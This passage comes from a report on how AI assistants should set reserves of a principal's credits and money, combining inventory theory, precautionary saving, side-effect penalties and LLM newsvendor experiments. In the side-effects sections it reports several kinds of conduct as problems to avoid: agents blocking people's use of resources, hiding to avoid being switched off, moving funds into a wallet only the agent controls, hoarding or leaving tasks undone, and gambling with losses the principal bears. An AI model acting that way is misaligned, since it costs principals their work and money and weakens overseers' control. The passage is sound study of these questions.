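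Arrow and colleagues suggest checking such an estimate against the probability of running out that it implies. A limit on that probability can also be checked against the value it implies for an urgent task. Suppose the principal says her assistant should run out in no more than 5% of months. The assistant must then reserve six credits, and reserving the sixth makes sense only if meeting an urgent task is worth at least 477 to her, or about as much as twelve ordinary tasks. If that value seems too high to her, the 5% limit is too strict.

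The number of credits to protect also depends on whether there are substitutes and whether leftover credits keep any value. Suppose a model that uses no credits can do an ordinary task for a value of 25. A credit then adds only 15 to that task, and the assistant should protect five. If each leftover credit is worth s at the end of the month, the assistant should subtract s from both p₁ and p₂. At s = 20, it should protect four credits. As s approaches 40, the assistant no longer has a reason to spend credits on ordinary tasks.

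The assistant can't set the reserve from the average number of urgent tasks alone. Suppose six arrive together in half of all months and none in the rest. The mean is still 3, but the chance of needing the sixth credit is 50%, so the assistant should protect six. If instead twelve arrive together in one month out of four, no credit has more than a 25% chance of being needed, and the assistant should protect none.

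Requests often come in clusters, which can make demand more variable than a Poisson model predicts. *Revenue Management* (McGill and van Ryzin, 1999) reports that for a fare class with mean demand of 100, a Poisson model implies a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, while airlines see 25% to over 100%. It also warns that booking records understate demand, because an airline that has closed a fare doesn't record everyone who wanted it. An assistant's records can have the same gap. If it often declines work to save credits, its principal may stop asking, and the assistant will then underestimate how much she wants.

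Most principals have more than two kinds of task. Airlines commonly treat all the more valuable later requests as one type with an average value and then apply Littlewood's rule. Suppose that, besides the urgent tasks, an average of two tasks worth 60 will come after the ordinary ones. The assistant can then expect five later requests with an average value of 84. The chance of at least five requests is 0.56, which is above the ratio 40/84, or 0.476, and the chance of at least six is 0.38, which is below it, so the assistant should protect five credits. The exact method also gives five if the tasks worth 60 arrive before the urgent ones. Applying Littlewood's rule to each type separately and adding the results would give four.

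### How the shadow price changes with time

Littlewood's rule assumes that all the ordinary tasks come first. If the two kinds are mixed, the assistant can calculate the value of its stock backwards from the last day. Let Vₜ(x) be the expected value of x credits with t days left, and suppose that at most one task arrives each day. A task of type j, worth pⱼ, arrives with probability λⱼ. In the form that Gallego and Topaloglu give,

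Vₜ(x) = Vₜ₋₁(x) + Σ λⱼ × max{pⱼ − ΔVₜ₋₁(x), 0},

ΔVₜ₋₁(x) = Vₜ₋₁(x) − Vₜ₋₁(x − 1).

The calculation starts from Vₜ(0) = 0 and from V₀(x) = 0, since leftover credits lapse. The difference ΔVₜ₋₁(x) is the future value lost by using one of x credits today. The assistant should take on any task worth at least that much.

Suppose that on any day an urgent task worth 100 arrives with probability 0.3 and an ordinary one worth 40 with probability 0.5. With one credit and one day left, the assistant accepts either task, so V₁(1) = 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. With two days left, it should turn down an ordinary task, because the credit is worth 50 tomorrow, and accept an urgent one, which gains 50 more than waiting. So V₂(1) = 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65. The same method gives the shadow prices below.

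| Days left after today | Holding 1 credit | Holding 2 | Holding 3 | Holding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 46.5 | 28.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 55.2 | 39.6 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 63.5 | 44.5 | 36.1 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 89.5 | 73.8 | 56.9 |

An assistant with three credits should decline an ordinary task when five days remain after today but accept the same task a day later. This can look inconsistent to a principal who doesn't know about the deadline. Van Ryzin and Talluri prove more generally that the shadow price never rises as the deadline approaches if the stock stays the same, and that at any given time it is never higher for a larger stock.

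The last row shows how much the order of tasks matters. At 0.3 a day, ten days again bring three urgent tasks on average, and Littlewood's rule would again protect three credits. But the fourth credit now has a shadow price of 56.9, compared with 35 before, and the full calculation protects six. Ordinary tasks keep arriving, so a credit not needed for an urgent task can still go to an ordinary one. An assistant should therefore find out whether other useful work will come later, as well as how often emergencies occur.

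### Refills and top-ups

When a refill replaces whatever is left, as with Copilot's monthly credits, it acts as a deadline for using the old credits. If unused credits carry over, the value of having one more credit (its shadow price) falls only to what that credit will be worth after the refill.

Suppose the assistant has one credit on the last evening, and four new credits will arrive in the morning and have to last ten days, after which everything lapses. If saved, the old credit would be the fifth in the new stock. The same recursion values a fifth credit at 45.5, so the assistant should not use it on an ordinary task tonight. If seven new credits were coming, the old one would be the eighth and worth about 32, and the assistant should use it. An upcoming refill is therefore a good reason to spend only if unused credits lapse or the refill is large.

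Some assistants can buy more stock, or ask their principal to. The simplest case in Arrow and colleagues' paper has steady demand of x units a day. If each order costs K to place, whatever its size, and holding a unit costs h a day, the best order size is

S = √(2Kx/h).

When the principal has to approve each top-up, K includes the value of her attention. Suppose the work uses two credits a day, an approval takes $8 worth of her attention, and a credit costs 2 cents a day to hold because it ties up money and may expire. The assistant should then order 40 credits every 20 days. If an approval took four times as much attention, it should order 80 credits every 40 days.

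The assistant should ask for more credits while it still has enough to last until they arrive. If it uses two credits a day, and approval and delivery take three days, it should ask when it has six left. When demand is uncertain, it needs to ask earlier, because more tasks than usual may arrive while it waits. For this case, Arrow and colleagues analyse a rule under which the buyer orders enough to bring the stock back up to S whenever it falls to s or below.

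### When requests come faster than expected

Each urgent task the assistant completes uses one credit, which moves the assistant one column to the left in the table of shadow prices and makes the next credit worth more. But a burst of requests may also raise or lower the forecast, depending on what caused the burst.

In the first example, ordinary tasks are waiting now and three urgent tasks are expected over the month. If five urgent tasks have already come by the middle of the month, an assistant that reduces its reserve by one for each urgent task it has done will have no reserve left. Van Ryzin and Talluri explain that this method, which airlines normally use, makes sense when the total is known in advance. If five quarterly reports were due and all five are finished, the assistant no longer needs to save anything for them.

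If urgent tasks instead arrive independently at a known rate, the number in the first half of the month doesn't help predict the number in the second. The assistant should expect 1.5 more in the second half and protect two credits. If it was unsure of the rate, five early requests suggest that the rate is higher than it thought. If it gave its original guess of three a month the same weight as one month of observation, it should now expect about 2.7 more in the second half and protect three credits. Arrow and colleagues had already raised the possibility of revising the stocking rule as new demand is observed.

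### Saving against a risky bill

All of these rules maximise an average. McGill and van Ryzin consider this reasonable for airlines because they make millions of booking decisions a year, so good and bad luck cancel out. A single principal makes far fewer decisions, and eleven comfortable months may not make up for one in which she can't pay her rent.

Suppose a principal has $100 to spend over two periods, and the value she gets in each period is the natural logarithm of what she spends. Under this *log utility*, an extra dollar matters more to her when she is spending less. A bill for $20 will arrive in the second period. That leaves $80, which she should split evenly between the periods, spending $40 now.

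Suppose next that the bill will be either 0 or 40, with equal probability. The average is still 20. If she spends c now, she will have 100 − c or 60 − c to spend later. The best c makes the last dollar equally valuable in both periods, on average:

1/c = ½ × 1/(100 − c) + ½ × 1/(60 − c).

This reduces to c² − 120c + 3,000 = 0, so c = 60 − √600, or about 35.5. She should carry 64.5 into the second period instead of 60, and the extra 4.5 is precautionary saving. Most of the benefit comes when the bill is 40, because she then has 24.5 to live on instead of 20.

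*Saving and Uncertainty* (Leland, 1968) and *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) worked out when uncertainty leads people to save more. Besides a dislike of risk, this requires that the value of an extra dollar rise faster and faster as spending falls, which means that the third derivative of the utility function is positive. With quadratic utility, the value of an extra dollar changes along a straight line, so its average over bills of 0 and 40 equals its value at a bill of 20, and the principal should still spend 40 now. She would pay something to have the bill fixed at 20, but she has no reason to save more because it is uncertain.

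*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball 1989, published as an article in 1990) named the missing property *prudence*, "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty". Risk aversion, by contrast, is how much a person dislikes uncertainty. If v is utility in the second period and s is average spending in that period, absolute prudence is −v‴(s)/v″(s). A small risk reduces present spending about as much as a certain loss equal to half the risk's variance times prudence. With log utility, prudence is 2/s. Here s is 44.5 and the variance of the bill is 400, so the equivalent loss is ½ × 400 × 2/44.5, or about 9. The principal should therefore spend now as if the bill were certain to be 29.

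Prudence can easily exceed risk aversion. At the same level of saving, she would give up only about 4.7 to fix the bill at 20, about half of that 9. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* proves that the precautionary motive is stronger than risk aversion for anyone whose aversion to a given risk declines as she gets richer. An assistant that set a reserve by asking its principal what she would pay for insurance would therefore tend to save too little.

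Small errors in the reserve do little harm in this example. If she ignored the risk and spent 40, the loss would be equivalent to giving up 0.9% of her spending in each period. If she treated the larger bill as certain and spent only 30, the loss would be slightly larger, at 1.3%.

### Reserves that last for years

A two-period model can't show whether a reserve should keep growing. Deaton (1991), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, studied people who receive an uncertain income every period, would rather spend sooner than later, and can't borrow. When their income in one period doesn't help predict their income in the next, they should spend everything if they have less than a certain amount, and save part of anything above it.

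Suppose a principal with log utility receives an allowance of either 50 or 150 each month, with equal probability. Unspent money carries over without interest, and she values next month's spending 10% less than this month's. If she has 60, she should spend it all, because she will have at least 50 next month. If she has 100, she should save some. The balance above which she should start saving is between 61 and 83. An assistant may therefore be right to spend a small balance down to zero just before a dependable refill.

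A reserve is worth keeping when the refill might fail. In Carroll's *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), savers face a small chance each year of having no income. Having nothing to spend would be disastrous, so they never run their savings down completely. They aim for a target ratio of wealth to normal income. They save when they are below it, because their prudence outweighs their impatience, and spend the excess when they are above it, because their impatience is stronger.

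Impatience stops the reserve from growing. A prudent saver with no preference for spending sooner would keep adding to it indefinitely as long as income remained uncertain. An assistant could easily behave this way, because it gives up nothing when its principal goes without. A reserve that keeps rising while the risks stay the same is a sign of needless hoarding. The assistant should set a target and, when the balance exceeds it, lower its standard for what is worth buying.

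### Whose prudence should count

The assistant should set the reserve according to the principal's prudence, because she will live with both the shortage and the forgone work. Arrow and colleagues considered a similar relationship between a department and its organisation. They wrote that the head of the department has to maximise expected value for the organisation, not for himself. Since he can't see what other departments are doing, the organisation can give him a set of internal prices. If he uses those prices to make decisions, he will also serve the organisation as a whole.

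A principal could do the same by telling her assistant to use a credit only on work worth at least 50. This single threshold covers many tasks she hasn't thought of. But van Ryzin and Talluri warn that a threshold is dangerous if nobody updates it as the stock runs down. An assistant told to accept anything worth 35 or more would spend all ten credits on ordinary tasks worth 40. The threshold has to rise as the balance falls, or the principal has to combine it with a minimum reserve.

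The assistant should still plan for its own uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the bill will be 0 or 40. But its principal may already know, and finding out is worth more than getting the degree of caution exactly right. In the log example, learning the bill in advance is worth about 3% of her spending in both periods.

An assistant might act as if its principal were much more risk-averse than she is. In the standard family of utility functions, log utility has a *relative risk aversion* of 1. If the assistant used a value of 4, it would spend 32.5 instead of 35.5, and she would lose the equivalent of only 0.4% of her spending. Excessive caution can do more harm with the credits. If the assistant treated urgent tasks as worth 1,000 instead of 100, it would protect six credits, and the expected value of the stock would fall from 513 to 455.

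The principal and the assistant may also both add a safety margin. Suppose the principal works out that three credits are enough but asks the assistant to reserve five to be safe, and the assistant adds another two for the same reason. The expected value drops to 418, barely more than if the assistant had reserved none. An assistant given an explicit reserve should therefore assume it already includes a margin, unless it knows of a risk the principal has overlooked.

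An assistant can also misjudge the scale of the risk. If the 100 it manages is part of its principal's savings of 10,000, and she can move money freely between the 100 and the rest, the uncertain bill justifies only about 4 cents of extra saving. An assistant that treats the 100 as her entire wealth would save an extra 4.50. Quota and non-transferable credits are different because she may not be able to replace them from her savings in time. If she can't, the assistant should work out their shadow price from the tasks they might be used for.

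### Where the two theories give different reserves

Inventory control and precautionary saving theories both compare the value of spending one more unit now with its expected value later, as in Liebman and Mahoney's model of an agency's budget. In both, a unit is worth less as the stock grows, either because later requests may not use it (inventory) or because an extra dollar matters less to the principal when she has more (saving).

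The theories differ on how a reserve should change when the future becomes more uncertain but the average stays the same. A prudent saver should always keep more. Under Littlewood's rule, the answer depends on how much ordinary tasks are worth relative to urgent ones. Van Ryzin and Talluri show that when demand follows a bell curve, the reserve is above average demand if an ordinary task is worth less than half as much as an urgent one, and below it if the ordinary task is worth more than half. A wider spread moves the reserve further from the average in either case. If ordinary tasks were worth 60, more uncertainty would be a reason to protect fewer credits.

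Risk aversion can also reduce a reserve. McGill and van Ryzin note that accepting a booking now is less risky than waiting for a better one that may not come. In the credit example, if no urgent task arrives, the principal gets a total value of only 280 from her credits when the assistant protects three, compared with 320 when it protects two. If her relative risk aversion over that total value is 4, the assistant should protect two. The risky bill has the opposite effect because she needs the reserve when the outcome is bad.

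An assistant should therefore ask what happens if a later request goes unmet. The principal's dislike of risk is a reason to spend on the current task if she would only miss an opportunity, such as a discount, but a reason to keep more in reserve if she would suffer a loss, such as a penalty for missing a tax deadline.

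## Theory of assistants that do not know what their principal will want

The rules for setting a reserve need estimates of which tasks may come and how often, and an assistant with a new principal may have none. AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a designer gives an agent one task and says nothing about what else matters. Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no reason to avoid a *side effect*, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path. Using up a principal's credits for little benefit is the same kind of side effect.

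### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add an *auxiliary reward* for the future tasks that the agent could still do.

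Suppose the current task ends in state s. The algorithm draws a possible future task i from a distribution F and works out how quickly the agent could complete it from there. A completed task pays 1, multiplied by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step it takes, and an impossible task pays nothing. The auxiliary reward is

β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ(s) is the expected payment for task i if the agent does it as well as possible, and β is the weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible goal as equally likely and chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task.

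An older method rewarded agents for being able to return to their starting state. This does little to limit spending if the agent can't refill a balance, because its first purchase makes the starting state unreachable. The agent then loses the whole reward and has no further reason to be sparing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under the older method, breaking an egg reduces the agent's reward as much as setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task reward instead falls further with each additional task that becomes impossible.

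This simple version has a flaw, because the agent also gains by preventing other people from using things up. In the paper's example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once he eats it, no future task involving the sushi is possible, so the agent takes it off the belt. An assistant that spends its principal's credits would have the same reason to stop her from using them herself.

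The correction is a *baseline policy*, which specifies what the agent would do by default, usually nothing. The algorithm adds a hypothetical second agent that has followed the baseline from the start, and it gives reward for a future task only once both agents have completed it. In the deterministic case, the value of task i is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state the second agent would be in.

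Suppose a principal is about to take four of her ten credits. If the assistant does nothing, six will remain, so it gains no reward by blocking her to keep all ten. It still loses reward if its own spending leaves fewer than six. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no current task can't earn more auxiliary reward than it would by following the baseline. The proof doesn't cover chance events, such as a withdrawal that the principal may or may not make.

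### Penalising gains as well as losses

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had proposed a related method, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, which can be random. For each action a, the agent compares how well it could do on each of them after acting and after doing nothing, written ∅. It then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

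where R is the task reward, Qᵢ is the best the agent could then do on the ith extra reward, and λ is the penalty weight.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be switched off from hiding to preserve its abilities. The penalty on gains also discourages an assistant from buying extra credits just in case.

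The method can also stop an agent from doing its job. In the tests, completing the task earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could do nothing afterward. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished when λ was above 1. An assistant that weighted the penalty too heavily would likewise leave a report unwritten to save the money budgeted for it.

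This method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, while Krakovna and colleagues compare with doing nothing from the start. Both comparisons can go wrong with purchases. Suppose an assistant starts a free trial to finish a task, and the trial will become a paid subscription unless someone cancels it. If the comparison restarts at each moment, the assistant takes the penalty for the future bills when it signs up. After that, doing nothing leads to the bills, so it has no reason to cancel. Comparing with doing nothing from the start gives it a reason to cancel, but also gives an assistant that has just bought a printer for its principal a reason to return it, because the refund would restore the balance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call both kinds of reversal *offsetting* and conclude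 that no existing baseline allows the useful kind while preventing the harmful kind.

Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues want it to show what would happen by default, even if that is bad, because the agent wouldn't have caused it. Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe, and point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent driving a car on a highway. The second view suits an assistant whose job includes maintaining things. If it normally renews its principal's domain name, the baseline should include paying the renewal fee. Otherwise, the assistant would count the fee as a loss of options but wouldn't count the loss of the domain name as something it caused.

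### When the principal reveals her wishes later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the problem that side effect penalties are meant to solve. In the model, an assistant at first knows only a probability distribution over what its human might want. The human later reveals the true reward function, which the assistant then pursues. The paper proves that the best policy before the reveal maximises the sum of the average reward the assistant collects while it waits and the average value of what it will be able to achieve once it knows.

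If the assistant knows only how long it will have to wait on average, the paper recommends assuming a constant probability p of finding out at each step. The best policy then maximises

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V_R(s)]

at each step, where V_R(s) is the most the assistant could achieve from state s if R turned out to be the true reward. It discounts each later step by (1 − p)γ.

Suppose an assistant has one credit that it could use today on work worth 40. On each day from tomorrow, there is a probability p that the principal will name a use worth 100. Every day of delay reduces the value of any use by 10%. Keeping the credit for her is worth

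100 × 0.9p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)),

which is about 47 if p is 10% and 31 if p is 5%. The two choices break even at 7.4%, or an average wait of 13.5 days. As the expected wait grows without limit, the assistant can do no better than choose what is best on average now.

### How the assumed tasks and the weight set the reserve

Now suppose an assistant has ten credits and a report to write. The first credit it spends on the report adds 10 to the report's value, the second adds 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Afterwards, the principal may reveal one more job, worth 65 to her. There is a 60% chance that the job needs two credits, a 10% chance that it needs six, and a 30% chance that there is no job. Any remaining credits then lapse.

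Keeping two credits lowers the report's value by 2 + 1 = 3 and adds 0.6 × 65 = 39 in expected later value. Keeping six lowers the report's value by 21 and adds 45.5, so the assistant should keep two.

An assistant with no information about later jobs might follow Krakovna and colleagues and treat all of them as equally likely. If it also assumes that a job will certainly come, and that the job is equally likely to need any number of credits from one to ten, then each credit it keeps appears to add a tenth of the job's value.

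| Assumption about the later job | Weight on the job | Credits kept | Actual expected value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later job | – | 0 | 55 |
| Correct probabilities | 65 | 2 | 91 |
| Correct probabilities | 130 | 2 | 91 |
| All sizes equally likely | 65 | 6 | 79.5 |
| All sizes equally likely | 130 | 10 | 45.5 |

If the assistant assumes all sizes are equally likely and uses twice the correct weight, it doesn't write the report at all, and the principal does worse than if the assistant had kept nothing. With the correct probabilities, the assistant keeps two credits at any weight between 5 and 180. In this example, getting the distribution roughly right therefore matters more than getting the weight right.

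Choosing the highest weight that still lets the agent finish its task would also cause hoarding here. Suppose the report counts as finished once the assistant has spent three credits on it. If all sizes are equally likely, the designer would raise the weight to just under 80, and the assistant would keep seven credits, for an expected value of 72.5. The method suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, but the quality of a report is a matter of degree.

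Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. For an assistant deciding whether to spend a resource, the principal's past requests are an obvious place to start. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify, and see existing penalties as ways to get reasonable behaviour without knowing the distribution precisely.

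Attainable utility preservation also has a proposed extension to several principals. Suppose a machine makes one tea and one coffee an hour, and can switch permanently to making two of either. One principal wants only tea and the other only coffee, and they have agreed to give coffee 60% of the weight. Switching to coffee scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 an hour, compared with 1 for not switching, so an agent that follows the agreement switches. The machine can then no longer make tea, even if the two later renegotiate. The extension adds a second term to the agreed score, p/(1 − p) times the weighted value of what the agent could still do for each principal, where p is the probability of renegotiation at each step. The extension is a sketch, unproven for this setting, but it suggests that an assistant should hesitate before turning a team's cash into credits that only one member can use.

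### From gridworlds to language models

Both groups tested their methods on *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On the four boards where Krakovna and colleagues could calculate the future-task reward exactly, their agent with a baseline caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. On a harder board, where a small neural network had to estimate the reward, the agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli scored agents on 1,000 random goals revealed after ten steps. The agent trained with attainable utility preservation beat an ordinary one on 78% of the goals on one board but only 49% on the other.

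These results are now mainly of historical interest, because an assistant built on a language model can list plausible later requests without learning the value of every square. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since applied a similar penalty to language-model agents, adjusting its weight after each outcome to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen level. If a designer counted only overspending as a bad outcome, this adjustment would not account for the harm from hoarding.

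An assistant can preserve options and still make some large purchases. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that an agent should carry out plans with large effects but pause to learn more about its goal when it is about to destroy option value. Training an agent to pause may require examples of pausing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training on examples of what not to do, and none of its trained variants learned to ask about ambiguous requests it had not seen before.

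### Keeping resources for the principal or for the agent

All these formulas measure what the *agent* could still do, which may differ from what its principal could do. Suppose an assistant moves $200 from its principal's account into a wallet that only the assistant can use. It can buy the same things as before, so its measured ability hasn't changed and it receives no penalty. But the principal can no longer spend the money without the assistant's help. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to pursue later goals may prevent people from correcting it, or move out of their reach.

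The two safeguards described above don't deal with a transfer like the $200. A baseline only removes the reward for holding more than the agent would have by default, and a penalty on gains only discourages it from acquiring more. A designer could instead measure what the principal would be able to do with the resource if she dismissed the assistant tomorrow. The reserve should stay where she can see it and withdraw it, and her withdrawals should not count as losses. Written rules can also limit what an agent may acquire.

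### When running out ends the agent's work

An agent's preferences can also diverge from its principal's when the agent must stop once a resource runs out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) models an agent whose budget rises with each gain and falls with each loss. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and collects nothing more. Losses beyond the budget don't count against the agent, but its principal may have to bear them.

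Their example is an assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. It has three options:

- It can ask vaguely for more detail, which always adds 1.
- It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20.
- It can give an extremely detailed answer, which adds 10 with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100.

The average results are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But suppose the budget is 10 and only one answer remains. The agent can then lose at most 10, so for it the averages become 1, 8 and 9. It therefore gives the detailed answer, and if that goes badly, the user bears the other 90 of the loss.

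When many answers are still to come, a small budget makes the agent too cautious instead. Suppose the budget is still 10 but 500 more answers remain, worth about 7 each. The moderate answer gains 7 more than the vague question, but has a 10% chance of ending the work, an average loss of about 350. The detailed answer halves that risk, but still leaves an average loss of about 175. Asking eleven vague questions gives up only about 66 and brings the budget to 21, where one bad moderate answer can no longer end the work. The agent therefore asks vague questions until its budget is above 20. A spending assistant that treats an empty balance as the end of its work would hoard for the same reason, even if its principal could top up the balance in a minute. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the best average result.

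The paper analyses two remedies. The first is to change the rewards. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 has no effect in the one-answer case, because the agent still expects to lose only 10. The designer has to reward a safer action instead. To make the agent ask the vague question, the designer would have to add more than 8 to the reward for its result. The paper's guarantee that this works applies only if the safer action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one.

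The second remedy makes the agent plan further ahead, which helps when its principal cares about a longer period than the agent does. A longer horizon reduces gambling near the end, but with a small budget it can also produce the excessive caution just described. For a spending assistant, a simpler approach would be to count the principal's whole loss and tell the assistant when she can refill the balance.

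The paper also includes a small test of five language models from 2024 and 2025. Each started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. Play stopped if the money ran out. With ten rounds, every model chose silver for the first round. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold when told to think as much as they needed, and silver when told to think as little as possible. The other two models chose silver.

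If debts don't count, starting with gold is correct, because the best plan that starts with gold ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the best plan that starts with silver. If someone has to pay the debts, the same gold plan is worth only $1.25, while choosing silver three times gives $4. The choice of gold shows how more careful reasoning can leave the principal worse off if the objective leaves out part of her loss. It doesn't show that a model would knowingly leave its principal with a debt, because the prompt didn't make clear who would pay.

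### What it costs to keep a resource

Keeping a resource can use up money, storage or work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares complete plans over a series of future tasks, counting what it takes to acquire, maintain and store a resource. Its resources are mostly products of earlier work, such as saved results and software libraries, but the same accounting applies to materials and, more loosely, to credits.

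If a resource costs C to acquire and κ per period to keep, and saves Δ per period, it pays for itself after H periods when

H × (Δ − κ) > C.

Suppose an assistant could build a searchable index of its principal's documents for $12. The index would save $2 a month in model usage and cost 50 cents a month to store, so it would recover the $12 after eight months. The assistant therefore shouldn't build it for a six-month project. If the index already exists, the $12 has already been spent, and the assistant should keep the index as long as it saves more than 50 cents a month.

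A resource can stop being worth keeping if its uses become rarer. Sunehag considers one that is useful only at periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the index cost $0.50 a month to store and saved $2 in each of those months and nothing in between, total savings would never exceed total storage costs by more than $4, and after 32 months they would be $4 less than those costs. An assistant that judges a resource by its early usefulness may therefore keep it too long.

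Sunehag also compares maintaining a resource with restoring it after a loss. If maintenance prevents the loss, it is cheaper only when its cost per period is less than the probability of a loss times the cost of restoring the resource. An assistant can use the same comparison to help decide whether to hold a reserve of credits or buy them when it needs them. Suppose holding twenty spare credits costs 40 cents a day, an emergency top-up takes $8 worth of the principal's attention, and the chance of needing one is 3% a day. Relying on top-ups costs 24 cents a day on average, so the assistant should not hold the spare credits if a top-up would arrive in time. If the chance were above 5%, the reserve would be cheaper.

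The comparison should also include the cost of deciding what to keep. An assistant that uses a dollar's worth of tokens to decide whether to save a 50-cent credit has cost its principal more than spending the credit would have.

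## Experiments on stocking and saving by language models and people

Researchers have given language models stocking and saving problems like those in the theory of reserves, and compared their choices with the optimum and with people's choices. The models often kept the wrong amount, and sometimes did worse than people. In the study closest to a principal's own finances, GPT-5.2 recommended large savings, then deep spending cuts after a job loss, even though the savings could have covered the gap.

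### Ordering stock before knowing demand

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-8B on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand.

Each model sold an imaginary product, the wodget, for 12 francs and couldn't keep leftovers for the next round. It played 15 rounds and learned the actual demand and its profit after each one. In the main test, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when a wodget cost 3 francs, because each missed sale lost 9 francs and each leftover only 3, and 75 when a wodget cost 9 francs. Liu and colleagues repeated each condition ten times and compared the results with orders people placed in an experiment Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

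People tend to order too close to average demand. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measure this pull with an *anchoring factor* α:

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ),

where q is the order, μ is average demand and q* is the best order. If α is 0, the order is optimal, and if α is 1, it equals average demand. An α above 1 means that the order is on the wrong side of the average. The table applies this measure to the average orders in Liu and colleagues' main test.

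| | Order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | α | Order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 0.57 | 175 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 0.66 | 169 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 1.04 | 158 | 1.11 |
| People | 177 | 0.65 | 134 | 0.78 |

When the cost of a leftover unit tripled, the best order fell by 150 units. People cut their orders by 43 units, but the models hardly reacted. GPT-4 cut its orders by only 7 units, and LLaMA-8B ordered more.

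At the low cost this did little harm, because ordering GPT-4's average of 182 every round would earn about 96% of the best possible profit. At the high cost, ordering 75 would earn about 114 francs a round and ordering 134, as people did, would earn about 45. Ordering 175, as GPT-4 did, would lose about 85 francs a round, so GPT-4 would have done better to order nothing.

An assistant with the same habit would make both kinds of error with its principal's credits. Suppose again that urgent tasks are worth 100 and that three will come on average. The assistant should protect five credits if an ordinary task is worth 10, but only one if it is worth 90. If it protected three in both cases, it would spend too many credits in the first and save too many in the second.

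Liu and colleagues also tested demand that clustered around the middle of the range (a normal distribution) and demand with a long upper tail (a lognormal distribution). GPT-4's average order stayed between 163 and 183 in all six combinations of cost and distribution, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225. GPT-4 therefore looked accurate whenever the best order happened to be near its usual one. With normal demand at the low cost, for example, it ordered 181 and the best order was 184. GPT-4o adapted much better to the lognormal demand, ordering 166 at the low cost and 139 at the high cost, when the best orders were 165 and 135.

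The models often explained their orders in terms of "balance". After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 wodgets when the best order was 75, and described this as balancing profit against inventory risk. Almost any order fits that description, so it doesn't show a principal that the assistant has compared the costs.

### What improves the orders

In a further test, Liu and colleagues put the newsvendor formula in the prompt and changed the demand range to 901–1,200, so that no sensible order could lose money. GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the optimum at both costs. GPT-4 ordered 13 units too few at the low cost, compared with 43 in the main test. LLaMA-8B still ordered 123 too few, and some of its explanations contained arithmetic errors.

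Liu and colleagues emphasise that some bias remained even without a risk of loss, and conclude that risk aversion doesn't explain it. The improvement seems at least as important for an assistant. It may have come from the formula, the safer range or both, but GPT-4o clearly could apply the formula when given it. GPT-4 was less dependable. In one round at the high cost, it wrote that the formula gave 225 and that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus, but the formula gives 75 at that cost.

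Zhao and colleagues ran 20 rounds with each of five models. When goods cost little relative to their selling price, GPT-4o had an anchoring factor of 1 if the prompt emphasised earning profit and 0.925 if it emphasised avoiding cost. DeepSeek-V3 had a factor of 1.375 and GPT-4.1 had 0.405, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. Asking Qwen-2.5-72B for slow, deliberate reasoning lowered its factor from 0.7 to 0.255 under the profit wording, and by a similar amount under the cost wording.

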